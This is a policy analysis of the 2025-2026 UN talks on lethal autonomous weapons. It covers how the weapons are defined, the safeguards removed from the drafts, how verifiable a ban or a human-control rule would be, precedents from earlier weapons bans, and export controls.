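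The fourth part covers the period before use and the rest of a weapon's life. States should review whether a new weapon is lawful, and review it again after any change that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. They should test it in realistic conditions, train its operators, and try to reduce bias in its data and automation bias in its users. These are recommendations for states to follow "in addition to their legal obligations". In its statement *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked for that phrase to be removed so that the measures could become requirements.

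Making the testing measures compulsory wouldn't settle how accurate a weapon has to be. The draft sets no maximum error rate and doesn't provide for an outside inspector. Suppose tests show that a munition mistakes one civilian truck in five for a military one. The army could comply with all the testing measures by finding this out and telling its commanders. Only the rules on use would then stop a commander from launching the munition near a busy road.

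The last part of the draft concerns accountability. States and individuals stay responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States "must" ensure individual accountability, suppress violations and investigate incidents. But the draft doesn't provide for compensation when nobody is to blame, or make manufacturers liable.

### The clause on making and transferring weapons

One paragraph of the December draft bears most directly on proliferation. Under it, states "shall refrain" from making, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL". They could keep, acquire or transfer the minimum number necessary for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. Unlike the rules on use, this paragraph would apply to manufacturers and exporters before anyone had launched the weapon.

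The clause's reach depends on how "cannot" is interpreted. A company that sells drones that hunt people could point to a trench system with no civilians for miles and claim that its product can be used lawfully there. If one possible lawful use is enough, the clause covers almost nothing. Lawyers who review weapons usually apply a stricter test, which considers normal or expected use, but the state that makes the weapon decides what use to expect. Either interpretation would ban a swarm that behaves unpredictably everywhere, but might allow one that becomes dangerous only near towns, because the draft's ban on unforeseeable effects depends on where and when the weapon is used.

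The clause also sets no conditions on the buyer. A state could sell a lawful munition to an army that regularly attacks civilians, or to one whose stored weapons end up with militias. Armenia's delegate raised this problem on 3 September 2026 by asking for language on the risks of transfer and diversion. The clause does not cover parts either. A cheap minicomputer or a downloaded image-recognition model is not a LAWS until somebody combines it with a weapon, and small autonomous drones spread largely through such parts.

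Even so, the clause would have given states a legal reason to refuse some sales, and negotiators could have tightened it later. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, removed it from the draft he circulated on 3 September. He said some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while a weaker "should" might dilute obligations that states already had. He thought the clause might return in future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text over it.

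### How the September 2026 report defines the weapons

A treaty's rules apply only to weapons that fit its definition, and delegates were still working on that definition on the last day of the talks. Earlier they had argued about the word "identify". In November 2024 the GGE provisionally accepted "identify and/or select, and engage", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Later versions required all three functions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the ICRC feared that some states would read "identify" to mean that a weapon had to set its own target profile, which many autonomous weapons cannot do. The December draft's clause on target parameters addresses this concern.

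Paragraph 25 of the adopted report characterises a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes loss of life, without an operator intervening.

Delegates disagreed about mentioning death. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Greece welcomed the Chair's proposal to add "with lethal force" because it considered lethality crucial, while Belgium feared that the phrase would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal ones. Delegates also disagreed about whether a weapon's capability should be enough for it to be covered. Israel preferred "to identify, select and engage", which ties the components more closely to those functions, but Britain, Norway and others wanted the word "can".

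The supporters of "can" largely prevailed. Before the report's adoption, the Chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. By this reading, a ship's gun with an automatic mode is a LAWS even while an operator is aiming it. So is a drone that normally has a pilot but can also find and attack targets without one. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the rules by advertising the autonomous mode as a backup.

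The international lawyer Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, considers the agreement a diplomatic breakthrough but the formula a mixed success. His first objection concerns "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated". Under the older wording, a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The Chair said the new phrase means the same thing, but Sari doubts this because "operating together" could also describe a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and the closest launcher fires. The combination might change from one attack to the next, so nobody could say in advance which components make up the weapon.

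Sari also objects that the focus on capability makes this problem bigger. A radar or a computer might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could contribute to an attack, and states might then have to give it a legal review under Article 36. He finds it unclear whether the delegates intended this, though he doesn't think it is necessarily a flaw.

The vague boundary matters little for rules on use, since the missile that kills someone is part of the weapon under any reading. It would matter much more for rules on trade, because if negotiators brought back the clause on transfers, exporters would need to know whether a surveillance radar or a data-processing system was part of a LAWS.

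Paragraph 25 also excludes a system from the characterisation if the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets", a phrase close to the American directive's "specific target group". Norway's delegate said this would exclude, for example, a weapon sent after one vehicle with a known licence plate or after a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road. In Norway's view, a weapon sent after three known soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would still be a LAWS. The Chair similarly explained that the exception covers a formation that people have picked out, but not a class of targets from which the system picks.

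The exception fits poorly with the emphasis on capability, because it depends on what people do in a given attack. The same drone could fall outside the definition when a soldier sends it after a specific tank and inside it when the soldier sends it to look for any tank. Commanders can apply this distinction, but a customs officer can't, because nobody has chosen a target when the drone crosses a border.

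Information about a target can also become outdated before the weapon strikes. Britain wanted the exception to depend partly on the circumstances of the engagement, and the United States suggested considering its timing. Israel objected to a proposal on the moment of engagement, arguing that the important judgement is the choice of target. On the last day, the Chair clarified what a group is but didn't say how recently people must have identified it. A convoy that has scattered among civilian traffic might therefore still count as the "specific group" that a commander chose an hour earlier.

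### What disappeared before adoption

On 26 September 2026, the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed three safeguards during roughly the last 15 hours of the talks. NV's summary of the article, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), lists them as requirements that systems function predictably and reliably, that ethical considerations be taken into account, and that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The diplomats worked behind closed doors with the cameras off. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that each of the two countries had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the staff of other delegations, and quotes a source who called the process "a death of a thousand cuts".

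The drafts and transcripts support parts of this account and show that other safeguards had gone earlier.

| Safeguard | December 2025 draft | When it disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Use only against military targets | "Military objects", as a "should" | By the July 2026 draft |
| No making or transferring of unlawful LAWS | "Shall refrain" | In the Chair's draft of 3 September 2026 |
| Predictable and reliable functions | Not in these words, but in the July 2026 draft | In the last hours, by the Post's account |
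| Regard for ethics | "Due regard", as a "should" | In the last hours, by the Post's account |
| Human review of targets | Only a human assessment of legal obligations | In the last hours, by the Post's account |

The predictability requirement is the easiest to trace. The draft that UNODA dates to 7 July 2026 required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, as the ICRC's August paper shows. On 3 September the Chair still defended the paragraph containing these terms, although he acknowledged that some delegations did not accept them as agreed IHL terms. When he summarised the adopted report five days later, he mentioned a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS "can be understood" but did not mention predictability or reliability, which is consistent with the Post's account.

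The removal of the predictability requirement is a serious loss. An engineer can test whether a program recognises tanks reliably in fog and redesign it if it doesn't. The report still contains rules on the use of LAWS, but without this requirement, commanders have more responsibility for judging a finished weapon in the middle of a war.

The ethical clause matters less because, in the December draft, it was part of a recommended measure on the chain of command and didn't specify which ethical considerations counted or what a commander should do about them. Removing it probably wouldn't change any attack, though it took out one of the few parts of the text that reflected the argument from dignity.

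The reported rule on human review is the hardest to find in the December draft, which did not require a person to check every target. A weapon that waited for such a check would not be a LAWS, since a person would be intervening in each engagement. The closest passage called for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. The Post may have paraphrased that passage loosely, or it may have been describing a clause that delegates added later. In either case, existing law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that this duty applies to the particular object under attack. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets would therefore still have to verify, as far as feasible, that a sensor has found a launcher rather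 than an ice-cream van.

Austria's delegate confirmed on 8 September that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but did not say which delegations. The newspaper attributed the changes to the United States and Russia, citing three unnamed sources and documents it had reviewed. Neither government answered its request for comment. Yu adds that the deleted clauses resemble some in the American directive of 2023. If the account is right, American diplomats opposed international rules similar to those their own forces already had.

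The exact wording of the restriction to military targets is unclear. The ICRC wrote in August 2026 that the December draft had restricted LAWS to "military objectives by nature", but the copy on the website of Italy's disarmament delegation has "military objects". The ICRC may have carried the phrase over from a May 2025 version, which it also cited, or the Italian copy may differ from the official one. The difference matters because some objects are military objectives under IHL only through their use, purpose or location. The borrowed bus is not a military objective by nature, but a government could argue that it becomes a "military object" while soldiers are on board.

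Both versions refer to objects, so either would have advised states against using autonomous weapons to target people. That advice had been dropped by July, well before the closed meeting, and the clause on transfers was dropped publicly too. So the three changes that made headlines did not include the two that matter most for the spread of anti-personnel weapons.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the final report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. That seems fair, since negotiators could restore the missing clauses, though within the CCW they would need the consent of the governments that wanted them removed.

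### Three weapons under each design

The designs lead to different results for a ship's automatic missile defence, a munition that hunts radars and a drone that hunts people. The table treats each design as binding, but keeps the December draft's distinction between "must" and "should".

| Design | Missile defence | Radar-hunting munition | People-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Banned | Banned | Banned |
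| December 2025 draft | Allowed, with limits | Allowed where users can foresee its effects | Advised against, but not banned outright |
| ICRC's version | Allowed, with limits | Allowed against military radars | Banned |
| Restatement of existing law | Allowed | Allowed where lawful | Allowed where lawful |

Under a full ban, navies would have to remove the automatic mode from guns such as the Phalanx and rely on operators who can't keep up with a large attack. The other treaty designs would let navies keep that mode. The Phalanx fires at fast objects close to the ship, and its operator can switch it off, so it easily meets the December draft's limits on targets, area and duration. The limit on the number of engagements would have to be set more carefully, because a gun that stopped after ten targets would leave the ship exposed to the eleventh missile. None of the designs would by itself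 prevent another accident like the Patriot shootdowns, because that depends on how well armies carry out the measures on testing and training.

Israel has exported the Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon that its manufacturer describes as fully autonomous, to Chile, China and other countries, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). A full ban would require these countries to give it up.

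Suppose a commander wants to launch such a munition at a coast with two radars. One guides air-defence missiles, and the other belongs to a civilian airport but also serves the enemy air force. Under the ICRC's version, the munition could attack only the air-defence radar, because the airport's radar is a military objective by use rather than by nature. If the munition couldn't tell the two apart, the commander would have to choose an area that excluded the airport. Under a restatement of existing law, an attack on the shared radar might be lawful if the expected harm to civilians wasn't excessive. The December draft would give the same result if "military objects" included the shared radar.

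Under both the December draft and existing law, whether an army may use the people-hunting drone depends on the place. An army could hardly defend releasing it over a town, where nobody can anticipate whom it will find. But it might argue that the drone is lawful for half an hour over a trench that scouts have just watched, with no civilians nearby. The soldiers in the trench might surrender in that time, and lawyers would then argue about whether the commander should have foreseen it. The December draft advised against such attacks, but the September report no longer includes that advice, so armies are left to make the argument case by case.

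The ICRC's ban would end the argument, since an army could not use the drone even over the trench. The ICRC's blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) repeated the call for such a ban on 3 December. But the wording the ICRC proposed in August forbids states only to "develop and use" these weapons. At that time, the draft still contained the clause on manufacturing and transfers, which might have covered what the ICRC's wording left out. If negotiators added the ban to the September text without restoring that clause, a country could still buy thousands of drones designed to target people from a state outside the treaty and store them.

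## Would a ban or a control rule limit the spread?

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably mean fewer factories making them and fewer governments openly selling them. It would do little about states that refuse to join, and almost nothing about an armed group that builds a few drones in a workshop. A rule requiring human control would limit the spread less, because an army could buy drones that need a person's approval to attack and remove that requirement later. Drones with and without the requirement can look identical, so governments would find it hard to trust each other to follow either the ban or the control rule.

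### From a rule to fewer weapons

A ban affects supply first, because companies in member states stop making the weapon and their governments refuse to export it. An armed group that wants thousands of drones would probably have to get them from a state's factory, so the danger depends on how many states make them and how well those states guard them.

Suppose 20 states produce anti-personnel autonomous drones. Fifteen are careful, and each has a 5 percent chance in any year of losing a large batch to an armed group through theft, corruption or a reckless sale. The other five are careless, and each has a 15 percent chance. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one batch escapes in a year is

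1 − (0.95¹⁵ × 0.85⁵) = 79 percent

The chance falls to 56 percent if the fifteen careful states join a ban and stop production, and to 54 percent if only the five careless states do. An incomplete ban still helps, but the number of members is a poor measure of how much, since careful states are probably the most likely to join. The remaining producers might also make more weapons to meet the demand.

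A ban can also create a stigma that influences governments that never joined it. The United States stayed out of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, arguing that it needed them on the Korean peninsula. Yet Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the country produced no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none of the prohibited kind until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. Other causes probably contributed to this restraint, which proved easy to reverse. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that lets American forces use mines anywhere in the world. Stigma can sometimes influence armed groups too. The Swiss organisation Geneva Call has persuaded dozens of them to renounce anti-personnel mines, but stigma is unlikely to deter a group that deliberately massacres civilians.

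Criminal penalties would make it risky for engineers, company directors and arms brokers to help a foreign army obtain autonomous weapons. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposes that member states punish all prohibited activities and require soldiers and citizens to report violations. The reporting requirement could matter a great deal, because insiders may be the only people who know what a drone's software does. But the penalties would not reach an engineer in a state outside the treaty, and they would probably do little to deter members of armed groups, who usually face prison already. States also couldn't punish everyone who shares image-recognition software without criminalising a technology that has many civilian uses.

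Finally, a ban could reduce the pressure to match rivals. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, examine why some arms agreements hold and others collapse. They conclude that in wartime, armies hold back because they fear that the enemy will respond in kind, and that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference. A government that relies on this mutual restraint has to estimate whether its rival is cheating. In a simple model, it refrains from building the weapon if

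chance that the rival is cheating < cost of building the weapon ÷ loss from facing it without one

A government can tolerate up to a 50 percent chance that a rival is cheating if the loss from lacking the weapon would be twice the cost of building it, but only a 10 percent chance if the loss would be ten times the cost. An army that already owns piloted drones may need only new software, so the cost might be a hundredth of the loss, and a suspicion of just over 1 percent would be enough to make the government build the weapon. Stigma and criminal penalties help by making cheating less attractive. These figures assume that owning the weapon prevents the loss, which is doubtful if both sides' drones mainly help whoever attacks first.

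A control rule is weaker on nearly all of these points. Factories could keep producing and exporting drones that find targets by themselves, as long as buyers promised to use them under human control. The rule might usefully encourage manufacturers to include a radio link and an abort command, but it would also leave armies with large stocks of weapons that a single software update could enable to attack without approval.

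### One drone, two programs

A quadcopter with a camera, a minicomputer, a radio and an explosive charge could run either of two programs. The first finds a vehicle, draws a box around it on the operator's screen and waits for the operator to press a key before attacking. The second finds the vehicle, waits half a second and attacks. The programs might differ by a few lines of code or a single setting. An inspector who took apart two such drones, one with each program, would find the same parts.

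Gubrud and Altmann, who support a ban, acknowledge that turning a weapon that requires human approval into an autonomous one could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software, and that it is "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon has no autonomous option. A complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to verify, because most of them have no room for a crew.

Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armies would resist, since an enemy who learned how a drone recognises tanks could design camouflage to fool it. Even with full access, inspectors could confirm only which program the drone contained that day. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state could update its software after the inspectors left, far more easily than it could build more missiles or a nuclear enrichment plant.

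More inspections wouldn't solve this. Suppose an army has installed the second program on 2 percent of its 10,000 drones. Inspectors who test 100 drones at random have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one with the program. But if the army installs it only after the inspectors leave, they would find none even if they tested all 10,000. Ten technicians who need five minutes per drone could then convert 1,000 drones in less than nine hours.

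A drone's hardware gives some evidence of whether a person can control it. If it has neither an antenna nor a fibre-optic cable, no person can approve its target after launch. The absence of both was one reason investigators suspected that the drones in Zaporizhzhia were autonomous. A treaty could require a communication link on every armed drone that carries recognition software, and inspectors could check for one. But finding a link would tell them only that a person could approve an attack, not whether the drone requires that approval.

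Gubrud and Altmann put more faith in detecting preparations. They expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing in autonomous mode, which would be hard to conceal. This is convincing for a swarm, whose members have to practise together, but less so for a single drone, because an army can learn a lot from a version that needs human approval for each target. Each time an operator accepts or rejects a proposed target, the army learns what the software would have done alone.

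### Proving that a person gave the order

Because they could not rule out a hidden autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking individual attacks afterwards. Their system relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes even one bit of the file, the code no longer matches. The system would work as follows:

1. The operator and the commander use physical keys containing their identity codes. When the operator selects a target and orders an attack, the console records the commands, the information on the screen and a video of the operator's hands.
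2. The army keeps the record. A tamper-proof recorder on the console stores only its hash and the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design is public.
3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation can ask the army for the original record and check that it matches.

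The design protects military secrets well, since someone who stole the organisation's database would get only meaningless strings of characters. It would also make it hard to invent an order after a shot, because the time on the console must be earlier than that of the shot.

Its biggest weakness is that it suits drones that return. A one-way drone destroys its glass box when it explodes. The console's records can then prove that someone ordered certain attacks, but not that someone ordered all of them. An army could also blame jamming, sometimes truthfully, for codes that never reached the weapon. It could also leave its secret autonomous drones off the register.

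Recorders would be harder to use on cheap drones launched in large numbers. Russia reportedly launched about 2,600 Molniya-2 and Lancet drones in one month, and investigators would struggle to match each explosion to a record. If a recorder cost $100, it would add a third to the price of the simplest Molniya. The system makes more sense for expensive reusable drones, which could carry a recorder at little extra cost.

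A record of a keystroke would show what the operator saw and for how long, so it could expose reviews that lasted only seconds, but it wouldn't prove that the operator thought about the target. Keeping such records would therefore help enforce a control rule among states that want to comply, though it couldn't catch a state determined to cheat.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann add routine inspections and national intelligence, which they expect to reveal any violation large enough to be a serious strategic threat. They thought these measures would be enough because the military benefits of cheating were "uncertain and hypothetical". Those benefits are much clearer now that jamming regularly cuts the link between pilots and their drones.

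Scharre and Lamberth consider several newer approaches. Software might one day prove how a program behaves without revealing its code, and continuous monitoring might detect any change to it. Engineers could also build a restriction into the hardware. These approaches would address the problem of updates, but an army could replace a restricted minicomputer with an ordinary one for a few hundred dollars unless inspectors also tracked the hardware.

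Another approach is to ban something that inspectors can see. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could prohibit all small armed drones, including remotely piloted ones. Cold War treaties set a precedent by restricting whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. The wider ban would be easier to verify, but armies would have to give up far more. Russia and Ukraine depend on small piloted drones every day, so such a ban has little chance while their war continues.

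Rules about visible behaviour are more promising at sea. States could agree on how closely an autonomous vessel may approach other ships and how it must warn them before using force. Other navies could see whether the vessel complied, regardless of its software. This wouldn't work for a small drone that nobody notices until it explodes.

### What earlier bans had in their favour

States have banned six types of weapon internationally, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017): poison gas, biological weapons, chemical weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth argue that for such a restriction to succeed, states must want it and be able to sustain it. Whether they want it depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible it seems. Sustaining it is easier if the rule is clear,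 armies can follow it in practice, each side can see whether others comply, and only a few states need to agree.

The table applies these factors to the main precedents and to small anti-personnel autonomous drones. It combines poison gas with chemical weapons.

| Weapon and year of treaty | Military value | Ease of detecting violations | Cost of making it | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low in battle, as effects are hard to control | Very hard, as laboratories also do civilian work | Moderate | Large secret Soviet programme |
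| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Moderate, as troops can wear protection | Moderate, with inspections | Moderate | Mostly good, but Syria used them |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low, as other lasers remain legal | Easy after use, from the injuries | Low | Very good |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate, higher on threatened borders | Hard in storage, easy once people find them | Very low | Good among most members, but five left |
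| Cluster munitions, 2008 | High against spread-out forces | Easy after use, from the remains | Moderate | Good among members, poor outside |
| Anti-personnel autonomous drones | Potentially high where jamming is common | Very hard before use, often hard afterwards | Low | No treaty |

The blinding-laser ban is the most encouraging precedent, because strong lasers, like drone parts, are ordinary commercial products. Scharre and Lamberth think the treaty has worked remarkably well even though it has no inspectors. Armies gave up very little, since they may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle people. The ban covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power, so better lasers haven't made it obsolete. Scharre and Lamberth think early bans are more likely to last if, like this one, they focus on a weapon's purpose. A ban on autonomous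 weapons designed or used to target people would also focus on purpose.

Fear of retaliation in kind has helped limit the use of chemical weapons, but it does little to protect people who can't retaliate. Armies have mostly refrained from using these weapons, even though they are useful without killing anybody, because they force the enemy to fight in masks and protective clothing. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate, and Syria's Bashar al-Assad used it against his own people. A ban on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness, since the people a repressive government might attack with drones usually can't respond with their own. Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect than drones, because they come in stocks that can be measured. By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stocks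 they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

The most worrying precedent is the ban on biological weapons, which has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Other governments learned much of the truth only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992. If such a large programme could stay hidden for so long, a small team writing targeting software could too. The defector's role also supports Gubrud and Altmann's idea of requiring citizens to report violations, though few people in a dictatorship would dare to.

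Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some don't explode until a civilian picks them up. Members of the 2008 treaty banning them have destroyed the stocks they declared. But Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons, and the United States sent Ukraine large numbers from 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025. The ban has therefore limited the weapons mainly among countries that were not fighting.

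Scharre and Lamberth find that armies follow complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances. Before the Second World War, states agreed that a submarine had to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Surfacing to do this exposed the submarine to attack, so navies soon abandoned the rule. A control rule could fail in the same way. It would allow autonomous drones only with adequate supervision, which requires the radio link that an enemy is trying to jam.

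An opposing argument favours a positive duty to keep people in control rather than a ban, because autonomy differs from the weapons that states have already banned. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of people who had lost legs, field hospitals could count the victims, and everyone can imagine being blinded by a laser. But a victim of an autonomous drone has the same wounds as a victim of a piloted one. Autonomy is also a function that armies can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off, which makes it hard to identify which weapons a ban would cover. A duty to keep people in control avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on defining a category of weapon.

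A control rule avoids part of the problem of definition, but armies have found rules of this kind hard to keep in wartime. A ban on weapons that target people reduces both problems. Its central idea is simple enough to attract public support, and the complications can go into the definitions, as they did in the treaties on mines and cluster munitions.

### The landmine treaty under pressure

The mine treaty is the closest test of a ban on a cheap weapon that armed groups can make themselves. It has clearly reduced supply. The ICRC says members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, which nobody can now steal or sell. But according to Abramson, the treaty has recently had more withdrawals than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined.

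Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs attributed the country's withdrawal from the Ottawa landmine treaty to its defence needs and the worsened security environment (*Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to start making mines again. Ukraine, which is still a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension, and it doesn't let a country at war withdraw either. Researchers found that Ukraine had been using mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

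Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga recently joined the treaty, which now has 162 members, only slightly fewer than before the withdrawals. But the new members don't make up for the lost ones, because the countries that left expect to fight a land war, while a Pacific island state was unlikely to need mines anyway. DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026) notes that permanent members of the UN Security Council and other states with large stocks have still not joined.

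MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by a mine-clearance charity, reports that mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than the year before. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition. But the figure is a poor measure of the treaty's recent success, because it includes munitions that aren't mines and because Syria's casualties rose by more than half as people returned home to land that was already contaminated.

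Apart from Ukraine, the states that ABC News names as recent users of mines are Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, none of which is a member of the treaty. It also names armed groups in 12 countries, and MAG reports that the use of improvised mines is growing. The treaty has therefore restrained most of its members but not the states that stayed out, and it hasn't prevented armed groups from making their own mines. A ban on autonomous drones would probably have similar results.

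Leaving such a ban could have much faster effects than leaving the mine treaty. A country that leaves the mine treaty must give six months' notice and then build up production and refill its depots. A country with a large fleet of piloted drones could prepare the autonomous software in advance and install it within days of leaving a ban. Even the mine treaty withdrawals were fast enough to worry the treaty's monitors, and Landmine Monitor (2025) quotes its ban policy editor as saying that five states renounced their obligations "in a matter of months". Negotiators could require a longer notice period and forbid withdrawal during a war, as the mine treaty does, but Ukraine's attempted suspension shows that a government fighting for survival may ignore such a clause.

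### Controls on exports and parts

Export controls could slow the spread before a ban is agreed, but the existing ones suit older weapons better. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded by seven countries in 1987, is a voluntary agreement among what are now 35 members to restrict exports of missiles and drones. Its strictest category covers those that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members should normally refuse to export them. A Molniya carries a few kilograms over a few dozen kilometres, so the regime hardly affects it. Long-range attack drones with small warheads fall into a less strict category. Iran, which supplied Russia with the technology for such drones, isn't a member.

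The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, which agree on lists of weapons and sensitive civilian goods and then each decide what to export. Russia is a member, but China is not. Members can add items only by consensus, so Russia can block new restrictions. The list of civilian goods exempts software that anyone can freely obtain, such as a downloaded image-recognition model. That exemption is sensible, because export controls could not stop people from copying public software, but it leaves one of an autonomous drone's most important components uncontrolled. Governments can do more to control models that an army has trained on battlefield images, since they can treat these as military software and keep them secret.

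The Arms Trade Treaty, by contrast, forbids members to export weapons if they know that the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. It also requires them to consider the risk of other serious violations and of diversion to someone else. Exporters can apply these rules without knowing which program the buyer will install, which is a great advantage for limiting proliferation. An exporter can refuse to sell any armed drone, piloted or autonomous, to an army that attacks civilians or loses its weapons to militias. China is a member, but the United States and Russia are not, and each government assesses the risk itself. The treaty covers combat aircraft and missiles, but it normally wouldn't cover a civilian quadcopter that a buyer later arms.

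Controls on parts work best when only a few companies make an essential part. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The United States was able to cut it off from advanced chips in 2020 because the chips, though made in Taiwan, were produced with American equipment. Small drones can use much simpler chips, and sanctions did not keep ordinary American processors out of Russian drones. Controls can still raise prices and cause delays, which matters more to an army that needs 100,000 minicomputers than to a group that needs ten. Scharre and Lamberth warn that controls may also encourage the target to develop its own chips.

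Japan is a rare example of a government successfully controlling the supply of a weapon. In 1607 its new rulers ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, and soon paid them salaries whether they made guns or not. By ordering very few guns, the government let firearms become almost irrelevant for 250 years. This worked because one authority controlled the craftsmen and no foreign army threatened the country. The policy ended after American warships arrived in 1853, whose crews found coastal cannons more than two centuries old. Drone makers, by contrast, work in dozens of countries, many of which have armed neighbours.

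These controls are therefore a poor replacement for a ban, though they would be useful alongside one. They can make it harder to acquire large numbers of finished weapons, especially for armed groups that depend on a foreign supplier. A ban that covered production and transfer would strengthen the controls by giving exporters a clear reason to refuse a sale, but the UN text no longer includes the clause covering those activities.

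### Is a narrower ban easier to keep?

A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be easier to sustain than a ban on all autonomous weapons, mainly because a country that obeyed it would keep its autonomous defences and so lose less if its rival cheated. In the model of mutual restraint, this smaller loss would let the country tolerate more doubt about whether its rival will comply.

The narrower ban would be harder to verify, though. If drones may hunt vehicles by themselves, a missing antenna is no longer a sign of a violation. A legal drone and an illegal one could both be fully autonomous and differ only in whether "person" is on the list of targets. Inspectors would need to look at other features, such as the explosive charge. A charge designed to pierce armour suggests that the drone's targets are vehicles, while one that scatters fragments suggests people, although it also works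 against trucks and other drones. The clearest violation would be a drone too small to damage anything but a person. States could make the ban easier to check by prohibiting all autonomous drones, except interceptors, that are below a certain size or carry certain charges.

Armies may also want anti-personnel drones more than they wanted blinding lasers. In Ukraine, piloted drones often hunt individual soldiers, and jamming gives both sides a reason to automate that work. A country with a long border and few soldiers might value such drones for the same reason Finland values mines. The narrower ban would therefore probably be least reliable where war is most likely, among countries that expect an invasion.

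A ban could still limit the danger of mass killing by armed groups. No state is publicly known to mass-produce small anti-personnel autonomous weapons yet. If the main drone producers agreed not to start, armed groups would have no large stocks to buy or steal, even if some of the producers secretly kept the software. At least China, Russia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States would have to join. A treaty without most of them would mainly bind countries that were unlikely to build the weapons in large numbers.

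## Why is there no treaty, and what rules apply meanwhile?

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons mainly because CCW members decide by consensus, and a few military powers, above all Russia and the United States, do not want binding rules. At the review conference in November 2026, a large majority wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The conference settled for two more years of work on a text that may never become binding. International humanitarian law still applies, but the only rules written specifically for autonomous weapons are national policies, voluntary declarations and the terms on which AI companies sell their products.

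### From Geneva to New York

The talks that began in Geneva in 2013 had produced 11 guiding principles by 2019, but no new law. Supporters of a treaty hoped to start negotiations at the previous review conference, in December 2021. Eleven days before it opened, an American official rejected a binding instrument and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, according to SpaceWar's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported that the conference agreed only to keep talking. Amnesty International UK blamed Russian and American opposition in particular. Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister still called for new law, and campaigners began to think they might need a process outside the CCW.

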